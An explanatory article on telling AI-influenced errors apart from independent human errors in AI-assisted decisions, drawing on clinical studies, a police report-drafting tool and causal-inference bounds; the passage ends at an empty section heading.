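# Telling AI-influenced errors from independent human errors: error attribution, near misses and responsibility

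## Which errors are being separated, and what the terms mean

When a person makes a wrong decision with the help of an AI system, the AI may have led them to the error, or they might have made the same error without it. Error attribution means determining which happened, in one case or across many. The problem arises wherever software advises and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which a program has marked suspicious regions, an engineer may act on a proposed diagnosis of an outage, a lawyer may file a brief that a chatbot drafted, or a driver may supervise a car that steers itself. Most of the field evidence comes from medicine.

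Telling AI-influenced errors from independent ones matters because they need different remedies. More anatomy lessons will not help a competent doctor if the software misled her, and withdrawing the software will not help if she would have missed the tumour anyway.

### From the case to the outcome

A hospital doctor who prescribes through an electronic system goes through a sequence that most AI-assisted work shares:

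1. A case arrives: a patient with a history, some allergies and a list of medicines to order.
2. The software produces an output. It may warn that two drugs interact, or show nothing. Showing nothing counts as an output, since the doctor may read it as an all-clear.
3. The doctor decides. She keeps the order, changes it or drops it.
4. Other people check. A pharmacist reviews the order, a nurse compares it with the chart, and sometimes the patient notices that the pills look wrong.
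5. The patient comes to harm, or does not.

Steps 2 and 3 can swap places. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) of the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, call each such arrangement a use pattern. In one, the doctor sees the advice and then decides. In another, she decides first and consults the AI only when unsure. In a third, the AI's confident verdicts go through without human review. The order matters for attribution because only a doctor who commits to a decision before seeing the advice leaves evidence of what she thought without it.

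### The two kinds of error

The aided decision is what a person decides with the AI's output available, and the unaided decision is what the same person would decide on the same case without it. An AI-influenced error is a wrong aided decision where the unaided one would have been right. For example, a doctor is about to order a safe drug, sees a false warning and drops it. An independent error is a wrong aided decision where the unaided one would also have been wrong. For example, a doctor orders two drugs without knowing that they interact, and the software shows no warning, but she would have ordered both without the software too.

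Under both definitions, the AI's output can be right or wrong. AI-influenced errors usually come from wrong output, but a doctor can also make one by misreading correct output.

Commission and omission errors describe how the mistake relates to the output. A person makes a commission error by acting on wrong AI advice, and an omission error by missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built both into an experiment. They gave 120 Australian medical students nine simulated prescribing scenarios, each with one dangerous order hidden in the list. In some scenarios the alerts were faulty: no warning appeared for the dangerous drug, and a false one appeared for a safe drug. A student who let the dangerous drug through made an omission error. A student who withheld the safe drug made a commission error,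 even though the "act" consisted of not prescribing. (Patient-safety writing uses the same two words more broadly. In PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, commission means doing something wrong and omission means failing to do the right thing, with or without a computer in the room.)

Some commission and omission errors are not AI-influenced. The "because" in the definition of an omission error seems to require that influence, but in practice researchers count the problems people miss while the software shows no warning. That count mixes AI-influenced errors with independent ones. With no alerts of any kind, Lyell and colleagues' students still missed the dangerous order in 49.1% of scenarios and left out the safe drug in 7.4%. Some of the students who made errors with faulty alerts would therefore have made them with no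 alerts.

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it or by luck. Suppose prescribing software proposes ten times the right dose, the doctor signs, and the pharmacist stops the order. This near miss is AI-influenced if the doctor would have written the right dose without the software. If she had misplaced the decimal point on her own, it would be an independent near miss. *Near Miss with Bedside Medications* (Wu, 2011) counts incidents as near misses if they never reached the patient or reached the patient without causing harm. *Updating Eindhoven* (Woodier, Burnett and Sampson, 2024) found no clear agreement on the definition among health professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries. The OECD's definitions, set out in *Name it to tame it*, reserve "AI incident" for actual harm and use "AI hazard" for potential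 harm, so a near miss would be an AI hazard.

### Automation bias

The best-known route to an AI-influenced error is automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine's answer instead of checking for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons for this, which are that people overlook signs that the output is wrong or believe the system is better than their own judgement. It also describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Avoiding effort does not explain every case, since Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after looking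 at all the information that contradicted it. Ordinary inattention is not a full explanation either. *Automation* compared the same events on the same tasks with and without a decision aid, and traced the omission errors to the presence of the aid. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. The size of the bias varies with task and interface. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent generative models make it worse, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The EU's AI Act names the bias in its rules on human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of a tendency to over-rely on it, but an overseer who is aware of the bias may still be unable to tell which past errors it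 caused.

### The person who ignores correct advice

People also err by rejecting correct AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls this under-reliance, and calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance. One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a disposition to regard the system's advice as inferior. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a more specific term from earlier work, "incorrect self-reliance", for cases where a person starts with a wrong answer, the AI offers the right one, and the person keeps their original answer.

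When someone rejects correct advice and makes an error, the error is independent if they were wrong before the advice and would have been wrong without it. In the prescribing experiment, students overrode correct alerts and ordered the dangerous drug anyway in 8.3% of scenarios. The software failed to prevent these errors, but it didn't mislead the students. Its designers may still have something to fix, for instance if doctors have learnt to dismiss every warning because so many are false, but removing the software would not have prevented the error. If the person would have chosen correctly alone but rejected the right answer because a machine proposed it, the error is AI-influenced, even though the advice was right.

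### The counterfactual outcomes matrix

Lehner and Yeo put all of this into one table, which they call the counterfactual outcomes matrix. It sorts each case by the truth, by the aided decision and by the unaided decision. Their running example is a clinician who reads images for cancer with an AI. They invented the figures to illustrate the method, and nobody measured them. Per 1,000 cases they come out as follows:

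| Decision with AI / decision without AI | Cancer present (200 cases) | Cancer absent (800 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Right / right | 135 | 550 |
| Right / wrong (the AI rescued the decision) | 25 | 90 |
| Wrong / right (AI-influenced error) | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong / wrong (independent error) | 30 | 90 |
| All errors with AI | 40 | 160 |
| All errors without AI | 55 | 180 |

With the AI, the clinician misses 40 cancers. Ten of these misses are AI-influenced and 30 are independent. She also raises 160 false alarms, of which 70 are AI-influenced and 90 are independent. Lehner and Yeo call AI-influenced errors of both kinds "counterfactual misses".

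The aid still reduces errors overall. Without it, the clinician would miss 55 cancers and raise 180 false alarms, a total of 235 errors. With it, she makes 200. The AI prevents 115 errors but introduces 80, so two fifths of the remaining errors are ones she would not have made alone. A hospital that compared only the totals before and after it installed the software would see the net reduction of 35 but not the 80 new errors. It could not calculate the 80 from the totals either, because different numbers of prevented and introduced errors can produce the same totals.

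Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, give the third row a formula. Write 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The counterfactual harm in a case is then

max{0, (decision without the system) − (decision with the system)},

which equals 1 only when the person would have been right alone and is wrong with the system. Averaged over the invented table, it comes to 80 in 1,000, or 0.08. The trouble is that each case yields one decision, with the system or without it, and never both. The quantity therefore belongs to the top level of what causal theorists call the ladder of causation, the level of "what would have happened instead", and Straitouri and colleagues stress that data alone cannot deliver it without further assumptions.

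One design that has been studied makes it unusually easy to see how a system can cause an expert's error. The system gives the expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires a choice from it. If the correct answer isn't on the list, an expert who would have given it without the system has to get the case wrong. Most software lets people disagree with it, so its design doesn't show what they would have answered on their own.

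### Why agreement with wrong advice proves little

An organisation's records often hold both the AI's output and the final decision. The obvious way to find the source of an error is to compare the two, and to attribute the error to the AI if the AI was wrong and the human decided the same way.

Suppose the AI read "no cancer" in all 40 missed cases in the invented table. It would agree with the clinician every time, so the comparison would attribute all 40 misses to the AI, although it caused only ten. In the other 30, the clinician and the AI made the same mistake independently. Such coincidences should be common, because hard cases are hard for both.

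Researchers who measure reliance ran into the same wall. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance on an AI as

γ = Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ],

the probability that the final decision *a* follows the AI's recommendation *y*ᴬᴵ, given that it differs from the person's own prior judgement *y*ᴴ. Where the two coincide, they leave reliance undefined. Von Felten and colleagues exclude the same cases, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed.

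Better measures therefore require people's answers before they see the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts advice acceptance, which measures only whether the final answer follows the AI's output, with the switch fraction, which measures how often people abandon their initial answer for the AI's. For errors, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, adopts an older proposal to count "negative consultations", in which a correct first judgement gives way to wrong advice. This comes close to counting AI-influenced errors directly, but it depends on a record of the first judgement, which many workplaces do not keep. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in more than one step, but when the AI's reading is already on the screen in a clinic, there is no separate first judgement to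 record.

A mismatch between the final decision and the AI's advice can also mislead, because the advice may still have caused the error. For example, if the right dose is 10 mg, a doctor who would have chosen it on her own might settle on 30 mg after the AI proposes 50 mg.

### Cause, blame and payment

After an error, people tend to confuse what caused it with who is to blame and who must pay. Even a perfect matrix would identify only the cause.

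Cause concerns what would have gone differently without a given contribution. This simple test works less well when a faulty output and a human lapse would each have been enough to cause the error. People use the cause to decide what to fix. For AI-influenced errors, they look at the tool's accuracy and at how and when it displays advice. For independent errors, they consider training or a second reader, and for errors that slip past the pharmacist, they look at the process. They can do this without blaming anyone. Wu describes a man who left an emergency department with a syringe of atropine, a drug that speeds the heart, packed among his blood-thinner injections. He tried to inject it at home, but the syringe had no needle and he came to no harm. The hospital's safety committee proposed a stop time on orders for bedside drugs, supervised packing at discharge and a warning label.

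Blame concerns whether someone fell short of what others could reasonably expect, and employers and professional bodies use the answer to decide whether to discipline or retrain that person. Someone who causes harm is not always to blame for it. In a case described on PSNet, a patient had a stroke during an angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. The procedure probably caused the stroke, but doctors had good reason to perform it and performed it properly, so the reviewers found no negligence. A person can also be at fault when their lapse made no difference. For example, a radiologist who signs off a scan without reading it is at fault even if the tumour was too small for anyone to see.

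Lehner and Yeo imagine a case in which questions of cause and blame are confused. A clinician misses a cancer, a review concludes that she would have found it without the AI, her superiors reproach her for deferring to it, and a malpractice suit follows and settles quickly. The mistake is to base the reproach on the review's conclusion, which is only about cause. Whether she was wrong to rely on the AI is a separate question, and in the invented figures, relying on it made her more accurate overall.

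Payment means compensation for the injured person, and the question it raises is who bears the cost of the injury. Fault-based law makes payment depend on blame, but a legal system can choose to separate them. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows her department's guideline and consults its new AI system about a patient with chest pain. If she takes the system's advice and it is wrong, a fault-based claim depends on whether she, the hospital or the manufacturer was negligent. Under a no-fault scheme, the patient can receive money without proving that anyone was negligent.

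## Establishing what the person would have decided alone

To separate AI-influenced errors from independent ones, an organisation needs an unaided baseline, an estimate of how people would have decided without the AI. The organisation sees only the aided or the unaided decision in each case, so it has to find a substitute for the other. Each of the five common methods for doing this puts some errors in the wrong group.

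### Committing to a decision first

A doctor reads the scan and enters her conclusion, which the system locks before showing her the AI's output. She then confirms or changes her answer. The record holds two judgements by the same person on the same case, which is more direct evidence about that case than any other method gives. If she changes a right answer to a wrong one, that points to the AI's influence. An error present in both answers points to an independent mistake.

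Asking a person to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation takes more time, because they have to decide twice. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that in many real settings people see the recommendation immediately, which simplifies the work and can save time.

Her first answer can also differ from the one she would have given with no AI available. If she knows that a second opinion will appear in a few seconds, she may search the image less carefully. She might then miss a tumour that she would have found alone, and her miss would be recorded as an independent error. On the other hand, having to write down an answer may make her think harder than usual, and once she has written it down, she may stick to it whether the AI's advice is good or bad. A hospital that tests its software this way but then lets staff see the advice immediately could underestimate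 how often the software misleads them.

Tejeda and colleagues compared the two arrangements by asking people recruited online to identify animals and everyday objects in distorted images, with help from one of three image classifiers of differing accuracy. Seventy-five people answered before they saw the classifier's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Another 60 saw the suggestion alongside the image. Depending on the classifier, final accuracy was 56%, 61% or 65% for those who answered first, and 57%, 62% or 68% for those who saw the suggestion at once. The researchers found no evidence of a difference between the groups. This is some reassurance that answering first doesn't change final accuracy. It doesn't show that people tried as hard on the first answer as they would have alone. The participants also learned the correct answer after every image, which doctors seldom do.

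People also sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one simply because they look again. An organisation can measure how often this happens by asking for a second answer on some cases without showing any advice in between.

### Withholding the AI on randomly chosen cases

An organisation can also switch the AI off for some cases, chosen by chance. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial called ACCEPT that does this at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, and the software marks possible polyps on the screen. The trial assigns patients to examination with or without AI by date, and the software switches itself on or off for the day.

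The automatic switch is important because doctors who chose when to use the software might save it for difficult patients, and the unaided examinations would then be the easy ones. The centre has to record whether the AI was on, what the doctor found and, where possible, what was really there.

Withholding the tool disadvantages the patients who go without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, by 8.1 percentage points. They considered it acceptable to withhold the software because colonoscopy with and without AI are both part of routine care. That argument becomes less convincing as the evidence for a tool improves.

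Randomly withholding the AI produces error rates for groups of cases. If a doctor misses a polyp on a day when the AI is on, no record shows what she would have done with that patient without it. She can also tell whether the software is running, because its marks appear on her screen, and she may look more carefully when it is off. Her unaided results would then be better than her usual unaided work, and the AI would appear to help less than it does. Switching the AI on or off by case instead of by day makes it harder for her to plan around the schedule, but she can still see whether it is running.

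### Running the AI in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software processes real cases and logs its output, but the people who decide don't see it. For each case, the organisation gets an unaided decision and the advice the AI would have given. The organisation can do this before launch, or for a comparison group afterwards, as in the Kenyan clinics that tested an assistant called AI Consult. Nobody benefits from the AI's advice while it is hidden, and someone has to decide beforehand what happens if it points to an emergency.

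Shadow mode shows where the AI could mislead people. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and clinicians who can't see its output get 70 of those 100 right. Wrong advice could then cause anywhere from 0 AI-influenced errors, if clinicians always ignored it, to 70, if they always followed it. The log can't narrow this range because it contains no decisions made with the AI's advice.

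Lehner and Yeo propose filling the gap with two sets of readings. In the first, clinicians read images without AI, and the software reads the same images. In the second, done only if needed, clinicians read images with the AI's help. They insist that different clinicians do the aided readings, presumably because people remember images they have already seen. The drawback is that no clinician reads both with and without the AI.

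Shadow mode also works well with random withholding. If the software keeps running silently on the withheld cases, the organisation can identify those where the AI's output was wrong and compare them with cases where people saw wrong output. Without the silent log, the organisation could compare only overall error rates, in which errors the AI prevents would cancel out errors it introduces.

A shadow-mode baseline from before launch goes out of date as the supplier updates the software and the hospital starts to see different patients. Staff also leave, so an error rate from two years ago may describe people who no longer work there.

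### Asking another qualified person

A colleague can read the same case without the AI. The organisation records her answer, her experience and the information she had. Each case takes a second expert's time, so most organisations could do this only for a sample of cases.

The method's weakness is that experts disagree even when no AI is involved. In radiotherapy, clinicians outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan before they plan the radiation, and software can now propose the outlines. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review by Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), reports that differences between people outlining the same target are the main uncertainty in planning treatment for most tumour sites. In one cervical cancer study it cites, the software's outlines were closer to those of experienced oncologists than early-career oncologists' outlines were.

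When an early-career oncologist accepts a poor outline from the software and a senior colleague draws a good one unaided, the difference doesn't show that the software caused the error, because the early-career doctor might have drawn a poor outline herself. A better comparison would use several colleagues with similar experience. If seven out of ten of them get the case right alone, she probably would have too, though she could have been like the three who got it wrong.

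The colleague also needs the same information the original clinician had. Baroudi and colleagues point out that clinicians who rate outlines in studies often lack the physical examination and other images they would normally have. The colleague also should not know how the case turned out. Lehner and Yeo describe a lawsuit, not involving AI, over a cancer that a radiologist had missed. His expert witnesses argued that only someone who already knew where the cancer was could have seen it on the original image, but the court awarded the plaintiff more than $800,000. To guard against hindsight, an organisation can mix the disputed scan in with ordinary ones without telling the colleague which it is.

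### Inferring the hidden judgement with a model

When people see the advice straight away, their own judgement leaves no trace. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to reconstruct it. The model first estimates how likely a person is to get a case right without help. Call this probability *p*. It depends on the person's ability *a*, the difficulty of the case *d*, and a number *s* for how sharply the case separates more able people from less able ones:

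log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s* × *a* − *d*.

The model then assumes that the person privately reaches an answer and compares it with the AI's. She keeps her answer if the two agree and switches to the AI's with probability *t* if they differ. This probability can vary with her confidence, the AI's displayed confidence and the AI's general accuracy.

With only two possible answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", the consequence for errors is simple. When the AI is wrong, the person ends up wrong with probability

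(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*.

The first part is the chance that she would have been wrong anyway, an independent error. The second is the chance that she would have been right but switched, an AI-influenced error. Suppose *p* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.5. The chance of an independent error is then 0.30, and the chance of an AI-influenced error is 0.35. If she is wrong, the probability that the AI's influence made the difference is 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54%.

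When a task has more than two possible answers, the AI can change a person's answer without causing the error. Tejeda and colleagues used images from 16 categories, so someone who would have mistaken a dog for a bear might switch to the AI's wrong answer, "cat". The AI influenced their answer, but they would have been wrong without it, so the error is independent.

The researchers tested the model on the 60 people who saw the advice alongside the image. These participants alternated between 48 images with AI advice and 16 without. The researchers used the model to infer from the answers when participants tended to switch to the AI's answer. The inferred pattern resembled the switching they could observe directly in the people who had answered before seeing the advice. People in both groups followed the AI more when they were unsure and it was confident, and when it was more accurate overall.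 This supports the model's account of how people generally rely on advice, but it is weaker evidence that the model can recover what one participant privately thought about one image.

The method saves clinicians from deciding twice on every case, but it still requires some unaided decisions. In the experiment, a median of 15 people classified each image without help, which gave a good measure of its difficulty. A hospital rarely has 15 independent readings of one patient's scan and would have to estimate the difficulty from similar cases. The model also assumes that people who are wrong are equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. If a distorted image of a dog looks like a bear to both people and the AI, they will independently make the same mistake more often than the model predicts, and the model will attribute too many of these errors to the AI.

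Later models allow for more variety in how people use advice. Li and Lu (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model how different forms of assistance change the weight people give to each piece of information, and report that people with different cognitive styles respond differently. *Mix and Match* represents decision-makers as a mixture of types that rely on AI in different ways, and infers the types from limited data on aided decisions. Both could make the estimate of *t* more realistic. But a model that predicts aided decisions well can still be wrong about unaided ones, because different combinations of private judgement and switching can lead to the same final answer.

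### What the record has to contain

All five methods depend on what the organisation saves at the time. For each decision, a usable record has these fields:

| Field | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| AI version | Whether the software that gave the advice is the one the organisation tested |
| Input | What information the AI had, and whether it gives the same output again |
| Output as displayed | What the person could see, including warnings, confidence levels and blank screens |
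| Time shown | Whether the advice came before or after the decision, or never appeared |
| First judgement | What the person thought before seeing the advice |
| Final judgement | What the person decided |
| Edits | Which parts of the output the person kept, changed or deleted |
| Reason for override | Why the person rejected the advice, in their words at the time |

Organisations can easily get the third field wrong. If a hospital stores only that the software gave a scan a cancer score of 0.62, a reviewer can't tell whether the radiologist saw a red box, a number or nothing.

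Police reports show what happens when some of these fields are missing. Draft One, a product of the American company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer is supposed to check and correct. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) investigated the product and found that it kept neither the original draft nor any edited version after the officer closed the window, so nobody could later tell which words came from the AI and which from the officer. EFF adds that if the officer had generated several drafts, nobody could check whether the AI had interpreted the audio differently each time.

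As of 2026, whether an AI draft is saved depends on which Axon system a police force uses. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026, revised May), Axon Records saves the draft to the cloud when the officer inserts it into a report. Axon Evidence keeps the text only in the browser tab, and closing the tab deletes it. Axon says it designed this so that no reports exist outside the force's own records system. The guide also lists a retention report for original AI-generated drafts, and Apolitical reports that American agencies can now configure whether to keep them. A force that keeps the original can compare it with the final report, which Axon (2025) describes doing as part of its own analysis of how officers edit drafts. Apolitical points out that without the original, an error the officer corrected cannot be seen in the finished document.

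Even a police force that keeps every draft has no record of the officer's first judgement. Before Draft One writes a report, the officer can speak or type extra details about the incident. These notes are the closest the process comes to an unaided account, but according to Axon's guide the system doesn't store them, although the audit trail shows whether the officer supplied any. If the final report contains a false detail, the stored draft may show that the AI wrote it first, but not whether the AI invented it or took it from the officer's notes.

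Some of Draft One's safeguards also make the edits harder to interpret. A force can require officers to change a minimum amount of text before they submit a report. This should make them read the draft, but an officer in a hurry could reword a few harmless sentences, and the log would record edits even though the officer had checked little. Officers also have to sign a statement that the report accurately represents their recollection, but by then reading the draft may have altered what they remember. An optional feature that gives officers a survey about their reasons when they discard a draft comes closer to recording why they overrode the AI.

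If a force has kept none of this, it has a problem of evidence, and there is also the question of who is responsible for the gap.

### Why the baseline moves

So far, "without the AI" has meant that the AI is off for this case, but it could also mean that the person had never used it. The two can differ because people don't always go back to their old way of working when the AI is off.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people without medical training to diagnose an invented disease. Each tissue sample had dark and light cells, and the correct diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong on one type, with a 40/60 split. The task was easy enough for people to notice these mistakes. In the second experiment, participants who had AI help misclassified 35% of the samples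 of this type, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. When the AI users then worked without it, they still misclassified 18% of these samples, compared with 5% for the others. On new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, the people who had used the AI leaned towards the diagnosis it had wrongly suggested.

The third experiment shows how this can distort a baseline. Half the participants worked alone and then with the AI, and their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37%. The other half started with the AI and then worked alone, and their rate went from 37% to 33%, which was not a statistically significant change. If an employer had data only from the second group and used their later unaided work as the baseline, the AI would appear to add 4 percentage points of error. Compared with people who had not yet used the AI, it added 30. The employer would therefore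 count most of the AI's effect as independent error.

Vicente and Matute suggest two explanations. People may have needed time to start paying full attention again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. Attention should recover with time, but a wrong rule might persist. The experiments tested lay people in one short session, so they don't show how long the effect would last in a clinic. Other work suggests that the carry-over isn't limited to this task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, across several kinds of judgement.

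Warning people about AI errors reduces the AI's influence on their mistakes but doesn't eliminate it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that people who learned how often the AI was wrong picked up less of its bias than people who learned how often it was right, even though the two figures were equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the last of the three experiments, people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it.

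Professionals may also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at the four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, on days when the AI was off. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

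If the AI caused this drop, any comparison that used AI-off days as a baseline would wrongly count the extra misses on those days as independent errors. It would also make the software look more useful than it was, because the software had lowered the doctors' unaided performance.

Whether the AI caused the drop is less certain. After the software arrived, the AI-free days were chosen at random, but patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after its arrival. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations, and an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) was also cautious about blaming the AI alone. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should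 raise it. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived. But they couldn't adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed per examination.

The researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, see "a genuine change in behavior". They were surprised that detection fell more at centres where it had started higher. Some of this larger drop could be chance, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

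A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after using AI than before.

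The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different software and counted different things. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they had never come to depend on it. The estimate for the less experienced group is imprecise, and three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. On this evidence, an organisation should plan for possible skill loss but shouldn't assume that it will happen.

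Skill can also improve. Clinicians using AI Consult in Kenya seem to have learned from its feedback. However, Pedersen and colleagues had expected the higher detection rate to persist after they removed the AI, and it didn't. Junior staff improve with practice whether or not they have an AI, so a baseline from their first month will soon understate their skill and make later AI-influenced errors look like mistakes they would have made anyway.

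The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to switch the software off next week should compare aided work with what its staff can do unaided now. To measure how the software has changed its error rate since it arrived, the hospital needs results from before the launch, or from similar people who have never used it. Permanently keeping the AI off for a small random share of cases would show whether unaided performance is drifting, but not why. Doctors who trained with the AI from the beginning have no earlier unaided performance to compare against.

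### Why asking people is not enough

People can notice an AI's mistakes and still follow it, which is a problem for the simpler approach of asking them whether the AI affected their decision. In Vicente and Matute's (2023) second experiment, 58% of the people with AI help said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the third experiment, and many of them relied on it anyway.

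Asking users whether an AI is a problem may not reveal its influence, because the people it misled most could also be the least likely to suspect it. In the first two experiments, participants who made more errors on the critical samples rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64. This relationship did not appear in the third experiment, so it isn't dependable. Tejeda and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's reports of how much they trusted an AI were not a reliable indicator.

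Some influence may be too gradual to notice. Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the AI's criteria and adopted them. Such a clinician could sincerely report ignoring the AI on a particular case while still applying its criteria.

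After an error is discovered, the answers become even less reliable. Lehner and Yeo warn that experts tend to overestimate their unaided accuracy, and that hindsight can convince them that they would not have made the AI's mistake. Both tendencies lead people to attribute too many errors to the AI. People who expect a reprimand for the error also have a reason to blame the software, while those who expect one for relying on it too much have a reason to deny that it played any part.

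People's accounts still have some value. A doctor may remember that she wrote "suspicious" in her notes before the software marked the scan as clear, and a reviewer can check the notes. Her reason for overriding the software is also more useful if she gives it when she rejects the advice. But such reasons cover only cases in which people noticed that they and the AI disagreed, and many AI-influenced errors happen because people never formed a view of their own.

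## Estimating the AI-influenced share over many decisions

A hospital can seldom establish what a doctor would have decided without the AI in a particular case, but it can run a randomised trial, withholding the AI in some cases, and compare the error rates with and without it across many decisions. Even with unlimited cases and the correct diagnosis known for every patient, the hospital would learn only these two rates. It still wouldn't know how many of the errors the AI caused, because each case is decided only once, with the AI or without it.

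Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, uses a website test to explain the problem. Half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The results would be the same whether the change affected nobody or made everyone who would have clicked stop and everyone who wouldn't have clicked start. Similarly, an AI that leaves a hospital's error rate unchanged may have had no effect on errors, or it may have caused as many as it prevented.

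### The range the two error rates allow

The aided error rate, *a*, and the unaided error rate, *u*, still rule out some values of *h*, the share of all cases that end in an AI-influenced error.

Every aided error is either AI-influenced or independent. Independent errors can't be more common than unaided errors, because the person would also have made them alone. If *a* is larger than *u*, the excess must be AI-influenced, so *h* is at least *a* − *u*. If *a* is no larger than *u*, there may be no AI-influenced errors.

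There is also a maximum. AI-influenced errors can't outnumber all aided errors, and they can only happen in cases that the person would have got right alone, which make up 1 − *u* of the total. Together:

max(0, *a* − *u*) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *u*).

Lehner and Yeo's invented cancer figures show how wide the range of possible AI-influenced errors can be. Misses and false alarms need separate calculations because they happen to different patients. Among the 200 patients with cancer, the clinician misses 40 with the AI (20%) and would miss 55 without it (27.5%). The minimum is therefore zero and the maximum is 20%, so anywhere from none to all 40 of the misses could be AI-influenced. Among the 800 patients without cancer, she raises 160 false alarms with the AI (20%) and would raise 180 without it (22.5%), so anywhere from none to all 160 could be AI-influenced.

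All three rows below would give a hospital the same trial results for the patients with cancer:

| Possible situation | AI-influenced misses | Independent misses | Cancers found only with the AI | Cancers found either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest AI-influenced misses | 0 | 40 | 15 | 145 |
| Lehner and Yeo's figures | 10 | 30 | 25 | 135 |
| Most AI-influenced misses | 40 | 0 | 55 | 105 |

The last row is hard to believe, because the AI would have to help the clinician find every cancer she would have missed alone and also make her miss 40 others that she would have found. The error rates are fully consistent with it, so the reason to doubt it comes from knowing how people and software behave.

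### The probability of necessity

People who investigate errors usually want to know what share of the errors the AI caused, rather than what share of all cases. Tian and Pearl, two computer scientists, give the general definition in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did happen. Here, the cause is showing the AI's output and the outcome is an error. In a randomised trial, the probability of necessity (PN) equals *h* / *a*, so its limits are the earlier ones divided by *a*:

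max(0, *a* − *u*) / *a* ≤ PN ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *u*) / *a*.

In the invented figures, the true value is 10/40, or 25%, for misses and 70/160, or 44%, for false alarms. A trial would show only that both values are between 0% and 100%.

A hospital that has not yet bought the software wants to know how often the AI would cause its staff to make errors in cases they now get right. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency. The clinician in the example would find 145 cancers alone and would miss ten of those with the AI, so the probability is 10/145, or about 7%. Those same ten cancers are a quarter of the misses that an investigator sees after the launch.

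### Comparing only the cases where the AI was wrong

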